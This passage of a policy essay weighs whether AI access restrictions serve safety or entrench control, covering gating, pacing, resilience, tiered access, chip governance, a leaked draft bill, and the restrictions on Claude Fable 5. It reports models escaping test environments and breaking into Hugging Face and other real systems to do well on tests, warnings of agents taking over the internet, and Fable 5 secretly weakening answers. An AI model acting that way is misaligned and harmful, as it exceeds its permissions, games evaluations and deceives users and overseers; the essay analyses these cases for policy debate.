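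| Proposal | Who would decide | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls (Anthropic) | The US government, ideally with its allies | Sellers of advanced chips and equipment; buyers in China would go without |
| Action against distillation (Anthropic) | Government, by means still to be chosen | Companies that copy models on an industrial scale |
| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | Outside testers would assess; the government could block | Every developer above a computing threshold, including Anthropic |
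| Standards body (Hassabis) | A board of experts, under federal oversight | Volunteers at first, then anyone deploying a frontier model in the United States |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Left open, beyond a role for governments | Nobody yet; frontier developers if governments used the tools |

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that gave the debate some evidence about what frontier models can do. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. They were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July. A day earlier, it had described a separate case in which a pre-release model got out of its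 isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had compromised real systems at three organisations when they were supposed to attack practice targets. A misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April and began its review on 23 July, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months.

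The incidents support part of the case for gating. They are direct evidence that frontier models can break into real systems. Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that the company applies to its public products, though they kept their safety training. Anyone who runs open weights can also run them without such filters.

But restricting access to a model does not protect people from mistakes made by those who have access. At least two of the models were unreleased, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The harm came from developers and their testers, who would have access under any gating scheme. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. In that case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*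 (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The incidents also provide no evidence about biology, where the argument for gating is strongest.

Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model run on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. OpenAI agreed that advanced models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. A gated programme might have served Hugging Face just as well, but only if someone had approved the company before the attack. An open model needed no approval, which is an advantage for a defender that does not know it will become a target.

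### Limits on those who hold the models

Even if a capability is too dangerous to give to everyone, its developer should not necessarily choose who gets it. Amodei largely accepts this. He wrote in June that AI would soon be too capable for either governments or companies to be safely trusted with it entirely, and that both needed checks on their power. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. For governments, he proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons. He also proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. Such a right would require whoever held the best models to share access to them extensively.

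Commercial pressure is another reason to seek limits from outside the developer. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain. Companies that ask for outside limits do not always support them in practice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

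The danger from those who hold a dangerous capability is harder to address, because gating was never designed to reduce it. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that give powerful actors a reason to cause devastation, for example when the state that strikes first can win a nuclear war. Vetting users does not help, since the people with the incentive already have the weapon. Amodei's greatest fear, a government with a secret and superior model, belongs to this category. A holder may also lose control of its system without meaning any harm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

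Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) responds mainly to the danger of losing control of AI. He writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, though he does not propose halting training, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

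Amodei's plan begins with evaluators from outside organisations who would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei explains that although Anthropic's published safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators could make the company's claims easier to check, but someone would still need the authority to act on their findings and stop a dangerous project.

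Amodei next wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government support. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nevertheless urged the companies, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), to set up a pacing framework immediately. Finally, Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, saying China would not join it.

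Pacing would restrain the organisations that hold dangerous capabilities more than gating does, but it would leave them ahead. Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the US lead. Pacing could therefore reduce the risk that a company loses control of its AI, while doing much less to stop a company or government from abusing AI that it does control.

Amodei also writes in his September essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This is consistent with his June proposal to let a government block dangerous models within limits set by law. But the embedded evaluators, the part of his programme that Anthropic could start by itself, depend on a company's promise. Democratic control would require a public authority that could enforce the promise and overrule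 the company.

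## The view that the two can be kept apart by design

People who hold the third view accept that some AI capabilities are dangerous and that whoever controls access to them gains power over everyone else. But they think a society can reduce the danger without giving any one company or agency lasting control. Their designs differ considerably in how much they restrict, but each has to specify who decides, who can overturn the decision, and when the restriction ends.

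### Restriction that buys time for defence

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepted most of the argument for gating but rejected the conclusion that governments should keep dangerous models from the public indefinitely.

Her reason is that each new best model costs more to train than the last, while the cost of reproducing any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that cares only about the most advanced models can therefore watch a few enormous clusters, but one that wants to suppress a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to watch more and more people who need less and less equipment. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed ever smaller amounts of uranium.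 Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and developers could build the best models' skills into defensive software before attackers have them. Governments could also guard against disease by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in broad-spectrum antivirals. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

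Developers can lengthen a buffer either by delaying open releases for a while or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, and forecasting takes nothing away from users. Toner thought in 2025 that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, so the time for preparing had already begun.

This design is attractive because falling costs end each restriction whether or not anyone repeals it. But Toner doesn't name anyone to decide how long a delay should last, and she is content for now with developers' habit of keeping new models private. The restriction also lapses for only one capability at a time. By the time the public has a given ability, the developer will probably have a stronger model with its own buffer, so a series of temporary restrictions could leave the frontier in the same hands permanently. Toner's argument does not cover competition at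 the frontier or loss of control over AI, and she is much less hopeful that people can adapt to the latter in time.

The buffer may also be short. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. If he is right, and biological defences take years, as Amodei says, most of the work on them would be unfinished when the buffer ended. Toner concedes that this could happen, and that she does not much like the odds if several new threats arrive within a few years.

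### Resilience in place of restriction

Preparation can also start without restricting access. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition treats access to the model as fixed and focuses on how much damage the people who have it could do.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University have made the fullest case for relying on this approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

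The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* develops the policy of resilience, meaning the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed fixes faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders made them standard tools.

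This is good evidence about tools that find flaws, but weaker evidence about AI agents that can also exploit them without supervision. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was rough. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government help might have reduced the damage.

Their theory of slow adoption also creates a problem for them. They argue in the 2025 essay that organisations take years to change how they work, and that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. They later add that an attacker can skip this slow process. But the hospitals, schools and power grids that most need better defences cannot skip it. Kapoor and Narayanan want public investment to speed them up, so resilience depends on institutions changing faster than the two believe institutions usually do.

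Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also control access, but to laboratory supplies rather than AI models, so they burden far fewer people. Advocates of gating can reply that screening is not yet good enough. Improving it should at least be quicker than developing a vaccine, though Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how much risk screening would remove.

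No single body would run a resilience programme. Legislators would fund it, agencies would share warnings, and the owners of vulnerable systems would do much of the work. This spreads power widely but also makes the programme easy to neglect. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions appeal to governments partly because a president can impose them alone, while resilience requires many institutions to cooperate. Recent US policy supports this view. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration was tightening control over frontier models when it proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

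Most supporters of resilience accept some restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run. The Stimson Center paper says that holding back Mythos may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warns that less well-meaning companies could exploit the precedent. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, and call resilience the most neglected defence.

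### Tiers and governed chips

A regulator could instead restrict only the strongest systems. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, anyone could download models in the learning tier and use them anonymously. Users in the exploration tier would increasingly have to register and accept monitoring as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and nobody could download them from a public site.

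An evaluator would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The system's tier would be the highest of the four:

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>)

A moderately capable agent that could act for long periods on delegated authority might therefore be placed in the top tier because of its autonomy alone. A developer could gain broader access within a tier by showing, for example, that a model's safeguards withstand attempts to remove them through training. Without such evidence, the model could be moved up a tier provisionally.

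The proposal favours having an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, classify models rather than leaving this to their developers. It includes no appeal procedure and no expiry date for classifications. It also leaves unclear whether a model would stay in its tier as technology advances. If the top tier means "near the frontier", a model drops out of it once better ones appear. If the tier depends on dangerous abilities, a model that can help someone make a virus should stay there for as long as the danger lasts. The paper concedes that restricting frontier access puts capability in fewer hands. A broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers are meant to limit this.

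Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, provides for both challenge and expiry. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, fears that restriction alone drives people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised copies, and deepens poorer countries' dependence on foreign providers. He would move the rules into the chips. A sealed security processor would check how a chip was being used and report on it without revealing the model. He proposes three rules to begin with:

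- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would check in periodically, and those that failed to do so would lose some of their capability.

Slowing a chip or revoking its licence would require several parties to sign the instruction cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to activate them. Independent auditors would inspect tamper-evident records, civil society groups could challenge decisions before review bodies, and the rules would expire unless the participants renewed them.

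These arrangements are thorough, but the technical rules have gaps. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. He criticises European rules for not covering changes this small, but his own first rule wouldn't cover them either, because it applies only to large training runs. His second rule would give more protection, but a model that runs only on verified installations is no longer open in the usual sense, because users could not copy it freely. For years, most of the rules would also not cover chips already in use.

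Gomes himself warns that officials could turn such controls against legitimate research, commercial rivals or political opponents. An expiry date is a weak protection if the people who hold the power also decide whether to renew it, and each new model would give them a reason to. Kapoor and Narayanan expect any serious attempt to stop AI capabilities from spreading to require increasingly intrusive powers. In one of their historical examples, the US government eventually gave up its restrictions on encryption, but in another, the surveillance that grew after terrorists began using dynamite kept expanding.

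### The Anthropic draft bill

A law can also divide authority, so that one body tests a model, another asks for it to be blocked and a third decides. Anthropic was circulating a bill of this kind in the US Congress when Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The expected harm would have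 to exceed $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

An official who wanted to punish a company would therefore need evidence that convinced a judge. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it.

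Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft protected the company too well. They preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft would also override several state AI laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions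 on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic promised to rewrite its draft bill's wording on state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative text, and that newer ideas, such as pacing, were not ready to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that starting from such weak terms was a bad sign in itself.

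| Design | Who decides | Who can overturn the decision | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation buffer (Toner) | In practice, the developer | Nobody specified | When the capability becomes cheap and widespread |
| Resilience (Kapoor and Narayanan) | Legislatures, agencies and owners of vulnerable systems | Voters and legislatures | Little or no restriction on models to end |
| Tiered access (MAIAM) | An independent evaluator or national institute | No appeal procedure | No expiry date |
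| Governed chips (Gomes) | Several parties jointly | Independent review bodies | At a set date, unless renewed |
| Draft bill (Hashim) | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A judge is involved from the start | No expiry date reported |

### What the checks cost

The complaint about evaluators concerns capture, since an evaluator who depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient, even if no single fee depends on the result. Licensing would help, but whoever issued the licences would gain influence over the evaluators. A government could favour those who reached the conclusions it wanted, even if they were independent of the developers. Public funding would not solve this problem if the same officials controlled both the money and the licences.

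The main objection to the court is that it would take too long to act and need too much proof. Under the draft, an evaluator has to find the danger, the department has to build a separate case, and a judge has to examine it afresh. Each stage makes abuse harder but also gives a dangerous model more time to do harm. A late order can still stop a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it cannot retrieve published weights.

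This difference suggests that the law should have separate rules for the two situations. A short suspension before an open release, lapsing within days unless a court extended it, would do little damage if the model were harmless and could prevent an irreversible mistake. The same power over a service already in use could cut off many customers at once, and officials could abuse it before a judge had seen the evidence. Even the short suspension would give the executive some of the unilateral power that Anthropic's draft was written to deny it.

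The draft's requirement of an imminent risk fits cyberattacks better than biological attacks. A capable agent can attack a computer system within hours of its release. Someone who wanted to make a virus might need months of laboratory work after getting a model's help. A judge might therefore find no imminent risk when blocking the model would do the most good.

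## How to tell a safety measure from a cover for control

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide whether a model was dangerous enough to block, but most restrictions on AI never reach a judge. When a company announces a limit and gives safety as the reason, customers, rivals and legislators have to decide for themselves whether to believe it.

People who ask whether a restriction is a safety measure or a cover for control may be asking about its motive, its justification or its effect. The motive is why someone adopted it. The justification is the case in its favour, which is equally strong whoever makes it. The effect is what the restriction does to the danger and to the distribution of power. A pretext is a stated reason that does not explain why the measure was adopted, so alleging one is a claim about motive.

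Knowing why a developer restricts access does not settle whether the restriction is justified, just as the bootleggers' selfish motive in Yandle's example does not refute the rule they supported. A developer that sincerely fears a pandemic might give its best biological model to only ten trusted laboratories, which might then dominate drug research for years. Another developer might block distillation purely to protect its revenue, and still keep a dangerous ability away from someone who would have released it without safeguards.

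Motives still matter because they help predict what a company will do next. A company that restricts access out of fear should relax the restriction when the danger passes or a narrower limit becomes possible, while one that wants control will probably look for another reason to keep it. Outsiders can observe how a restriction works, but they cannot directly observe the motives behind it, and a company with thousands of employees may have more than one.

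### Tests that do not require reading minds

Outsiders can check a restriction against eight tests:

1. *Specified harm.* The restriction should address a particular harm, with evidence that the model could contribute to it. "Safety" in general could justify restricting anything.
2. *Less restrictive alternative.* No narrower limit should prevent roughly as much harm. Someone who wants control has a reason to prefer the wider limit.
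3. *Like cases treated alike.* People who pose the same danger should face the same limit, whether they are partners, strangers or competitors.
4. *Published criteria.* People should be able to learn in advance what the restriction covers and how to qualify for an exemption.
5. *Visibility.* A person who runs into the restriction should find out.
6. *Appeal.* That person should be able to ask somebody other than the original decision-maker to reconsider.
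7. *Expiry.* The restriction should end on a set date or under a stated condition, unless someone renews it for fresh reasons.
8. *Self-binding.* The restriction should apply to whoever imposes it, unless there is a good reason for an exemption.

A failed test is evidence of a pretext only to the extent that pretexts fail it more often than honest measures do. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all pretexts are hidden from the people they affect, but only a tenth of honest restrictions are. Learning that a restriction is hidden would then multiply the odds of a pretext by five, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 36 percent. Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI. An evaluator also can't simply multiply the results of several failed tests, because one cause, such as a rushed launch, can produce many failures at once.

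### How the law applies such tests

International trade law offers a close parallel, because governments often keep out foreign goods in the name of health or the environment. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) permits measures for such purposes. Its opening clause forbids governments from applying them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. A measure with a legitimate purpose can therefore still fail because of how officials apply it.

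In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization ruled on a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect sea turtles. It accepted that the ban served conservation. But US officials had given some countries in the Americas three years to adapt and had given the four Asian countries that complained only four months. They had also rejected countries' applications without a formal hearing, written reasons or an appeal. The Appellate Body found this discrimination arbitrary and unjustifiable without having to establish what Congress or the US shrimp industry had wanted, so it did not need to decide whether the ban was also a disguised trade restriction. The United States kept the ban but applied it differently, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised version in 2001.

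The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict some rights for particular purposes, and Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that the Georgian authorities had reasonable grounds to arrest Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in 2013 on suspicion of corruption and abuse of office. But almost seven months after the arrest, officials secretly took him from his cell at night and questioned him about another prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts.

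The Court decided that a restriction with both a proper and an improper purpose violates Article 18 only if the improper one is predominant, and that the predominant purpose can change while the restriction lasts. It found that by the time of the night-time questioning, the authorities were holding Merabishvili mainly to get information from him. The judges inferred this from the circumstances, without a confession, and divided nine to eight. Article 18 binds states, not companies, but the same reasoning applies to a company's decision about its own model. A limit that began as an honest precaution should be reassessed if the company starts using it for another purpose.

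US antitrust law is stricter, and for some agreements between competitors, courts will not consider the safety argument at all. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether it was true. It held that antitrust law already rests on the assumption that competition is good, and that an industry which disagrees must ask Congress for an exemption.

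That ruling may soon matter for AI. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make these products in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, publicly agreed with it. They say it began with the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July.

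The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both positions fit the 1978 decision well. But the plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement, and US courts generally want more evidence than rivals saying similar things in public. If they do prove it, the companies will find it hard to defend a general slowdown on grounds of public safety. In his essay, Amodei had asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

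The law makes the self-binding test hard for companies to pass. A company that restrains only itself may lose its lead to a less careful rival, and if it gets its rivals to restrain themselves too, their customers can sue. A company can avoid both risks by restraining only its own customers, as Anthropic did in June.

### The four restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds safeguards that limit what it will do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier models.

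Anthropic explained the first three in its launch announcement. It feared that Fable 5 could make cyberattacks easier and cheaper, that well-resourced attackers could use it for dangerous biological research, and that companies in authoritarian countries would distil it and release the resulting models without safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers would look for requests of these kinds and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would be told each time.

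Anthropic disclosed the limit on frontier model development on page 13 of a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The announcement did not mention it. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage on 10 June. The limit covered work such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips, and Anthropic warned that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the user's request or the model's internal workings. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

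News reports disagree about what was hidden. WinBuzzer (2026) describes it as the limit on distillation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, correctly identifies frontier development but describes a silent switch to a weaker model. The primary source, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026, revised on 11 June), contradicts both. It refers to "the initial version of our safeguards for LLM development, which we have now replaced" (an LLM is a large language model), and adds that those initial safeguards modified Claude's capabilities while the model was running. The original passage also ruled out any switch to another model, and named distillation among the areas where users would see the limit. Anthropic's method therefore gave users a deliberately poor answer from the model they were paying for, rather than a weaker model's best effort.

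The table applies the eight tests to each restriction.

| Test | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Distillation | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified harm | Cyberattacks; strong evidence | Weapons; substantial but less certain evidence | Copies released without safeguards; an indirect harm | Faster progress by less careful developers; severity uncertain |
| Less restrictive alternative | Partly adopted, through access for verified defenders | Adopted in August, after a very broad start | Unclear | Adopted within days, by making the limit visible |
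| Like cases treated alike | Mostly, under published rules for exemptions | Partly; few researchers have an exemption | Careful and careless copiers face the same limit | Careful and careless rivals face the same limit |
| Published criteria | Detailed | A list of topics | One line | A few examples |
| Visibility | From launch | From launch | From launch | Only after the reversal |
| Appeal | To Anthropic only | To Anthropic only | Feedback to Anthropic | Impossible while hidden; now feedback to Anthropic |
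| Expiry | No date | No date, though since narrowed | No date | No date |
| Self-binding | No | No | No | No |

### Evidence of harm

The evidence is best for cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, and the break-ins disclosed in July confirmed that the model could compromise real systems. The classifiers also seem to do what Anthropic says they are for. In tests where nobody tried to bypass them, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks.

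The company treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological and chemical weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new ones, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Some of the trials were very small. In one, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. The trials support caution better than any precise estimate of the risk.

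The harm from distillation occurs only if someone copies the model's abilities and then releases the copy without adequate safeguards. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic has not disclosed enough about Chinese distillation for its claims to be fully believable. Lambert is a researcher who builds open models, so he has an interest in the question.

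Anthropic's case is weakest for the restriction it hid, the one on frontier model development. In the system card, Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, but says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also concludes that Mythos 5 is not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A smaller speed-up could still be dangerous, but the card does not show that this one is.

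Anthropic also gave three reasons for the limit, and each would justify a different rule. If the danger is the overall pace of AI, the limit should cover Anthropic as well. The system card also noted that the company's terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. That reason is commercial and applies to every competitor, however careful, and one section of the card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". Two days after the launch, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips, a reason that would exempt most US and allied developers. The company may sincerely hold all three, but only the commercial one fits a rule that stops every competitor and leaves Anthropic free.

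### Breadth and unequal treatment

Anthropic chose to make the biology limit too broad at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?", asked the day after Fable 5's release, triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut such switches by about 85 per cent in testing. A much narrower limit was therefore possible, but it took about two months to arrive. The company says it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. For anyone who wanted Fable 5 for something other than biology, the broad limit was the less restrictive choice.

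Anthropic made a similar argument for secrecy in a statement to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests by mistake. This trade-off is real, and Anthropic warned of more mistaken blocks when it gave up secrecy. But it had used visible limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a failure could be far worse. Lambert asked why AI research did not get the same kind of classifier. He considered the visible limits consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but thought the different treatment of AI research looked like an attempt to entrench its market lead.

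The estimate that the limit would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic does not address his point, because the limit's effect on competition depends on whose requests it affects, not how many. Very few people train frontier models, so a rule that stopped all of Anthropic's potential competitors and nobody else would also affect a tiny share of traffic.

Some researchers thought the limits reached further than Anthropic said. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI and chips, complained that the filters were already interfering with its work on running models efficiently, according to Futurism. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of the work. While the limit was hidden, such people could not tell whether Anthropic had weakened an answer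 or Fable 5 had done badly on its own. They also could not report mistakes, so Anthropic would have had less information for correcting them.

### Who can get an exemption, and from whom

By October, Anthropic had published detailed rules for exemptions from the cybersecurity limit. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers three levels of access. Individuals need government identification and can apply only for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, must provide more evidence. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. This rule may keep out good new firms, but they can see what they need to do to qualify. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together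 with the US government.

A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but only to Anthropic. The company may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Because the same company writes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints, this process falls short of an appeal.

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August, Anthropic was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government. AI developers may have no way to apply, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for verification in only two fields, cybersecurity and life sciences.

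All four restrictions were still in force in the October version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which gave no end date for any of them. Users who think a classifier has made a mistake can send feedback, but Anthropic may still charge them for a blocked request about biology, distillation or frontier development, even if they received no answer. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that mistakes are rarest in those three areas.

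### Should the leading developer bind itself?

None of the restrictions bound Anthropic. The announcement that described the block on most biology requests also reported that Anthropic's own scientists had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because if the danger comes from malicious users, a developer can reasonably exempt staff it has vetted and supervises. Similarly, a pharmacist who locks up opioids may keep a key, because the lock is there to stop misuse and she can be held responsible for what she does with the drugs.

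That defence is harder to make for frontier development, where the stated danger comes from the activity itself. Jeremy Howard's early argument against AI restrictions concerned this same gap between insiders and everyone else. The day after the release, in posts quoted by Willison, he argued that a company that has the best model and wants to slow AI's improvement of itself should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. He said Anthropic had done the reverse, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard was asking Anthropic to follow its own reasoning, though he did not want a slowdown himself.

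He was wrong to say that his rule would "by definition" stop the frontier from advancing. Rivals could use the best model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop, and another company could overtake it. But the rule would prevent a company from using its lead to extend that lead, which is what critics of concentration fear most.

Anthropic could reply that it takes more care than its rivals, so progress at Anthropic is safer than progress elsewhere. A rule based on that claim would list the necessary safeguards and admit every developer that had them. The June rule sorted people by whether they were building frontier models, regardless of how safely they were doing it. Anthropic could also raise the serious objection that stopping alone would achieve little. Amodei's September proposal to pace all frontier developers partly answers Howard, since it would bind Anthropic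 too. The proposal also led to the antitrust suit.

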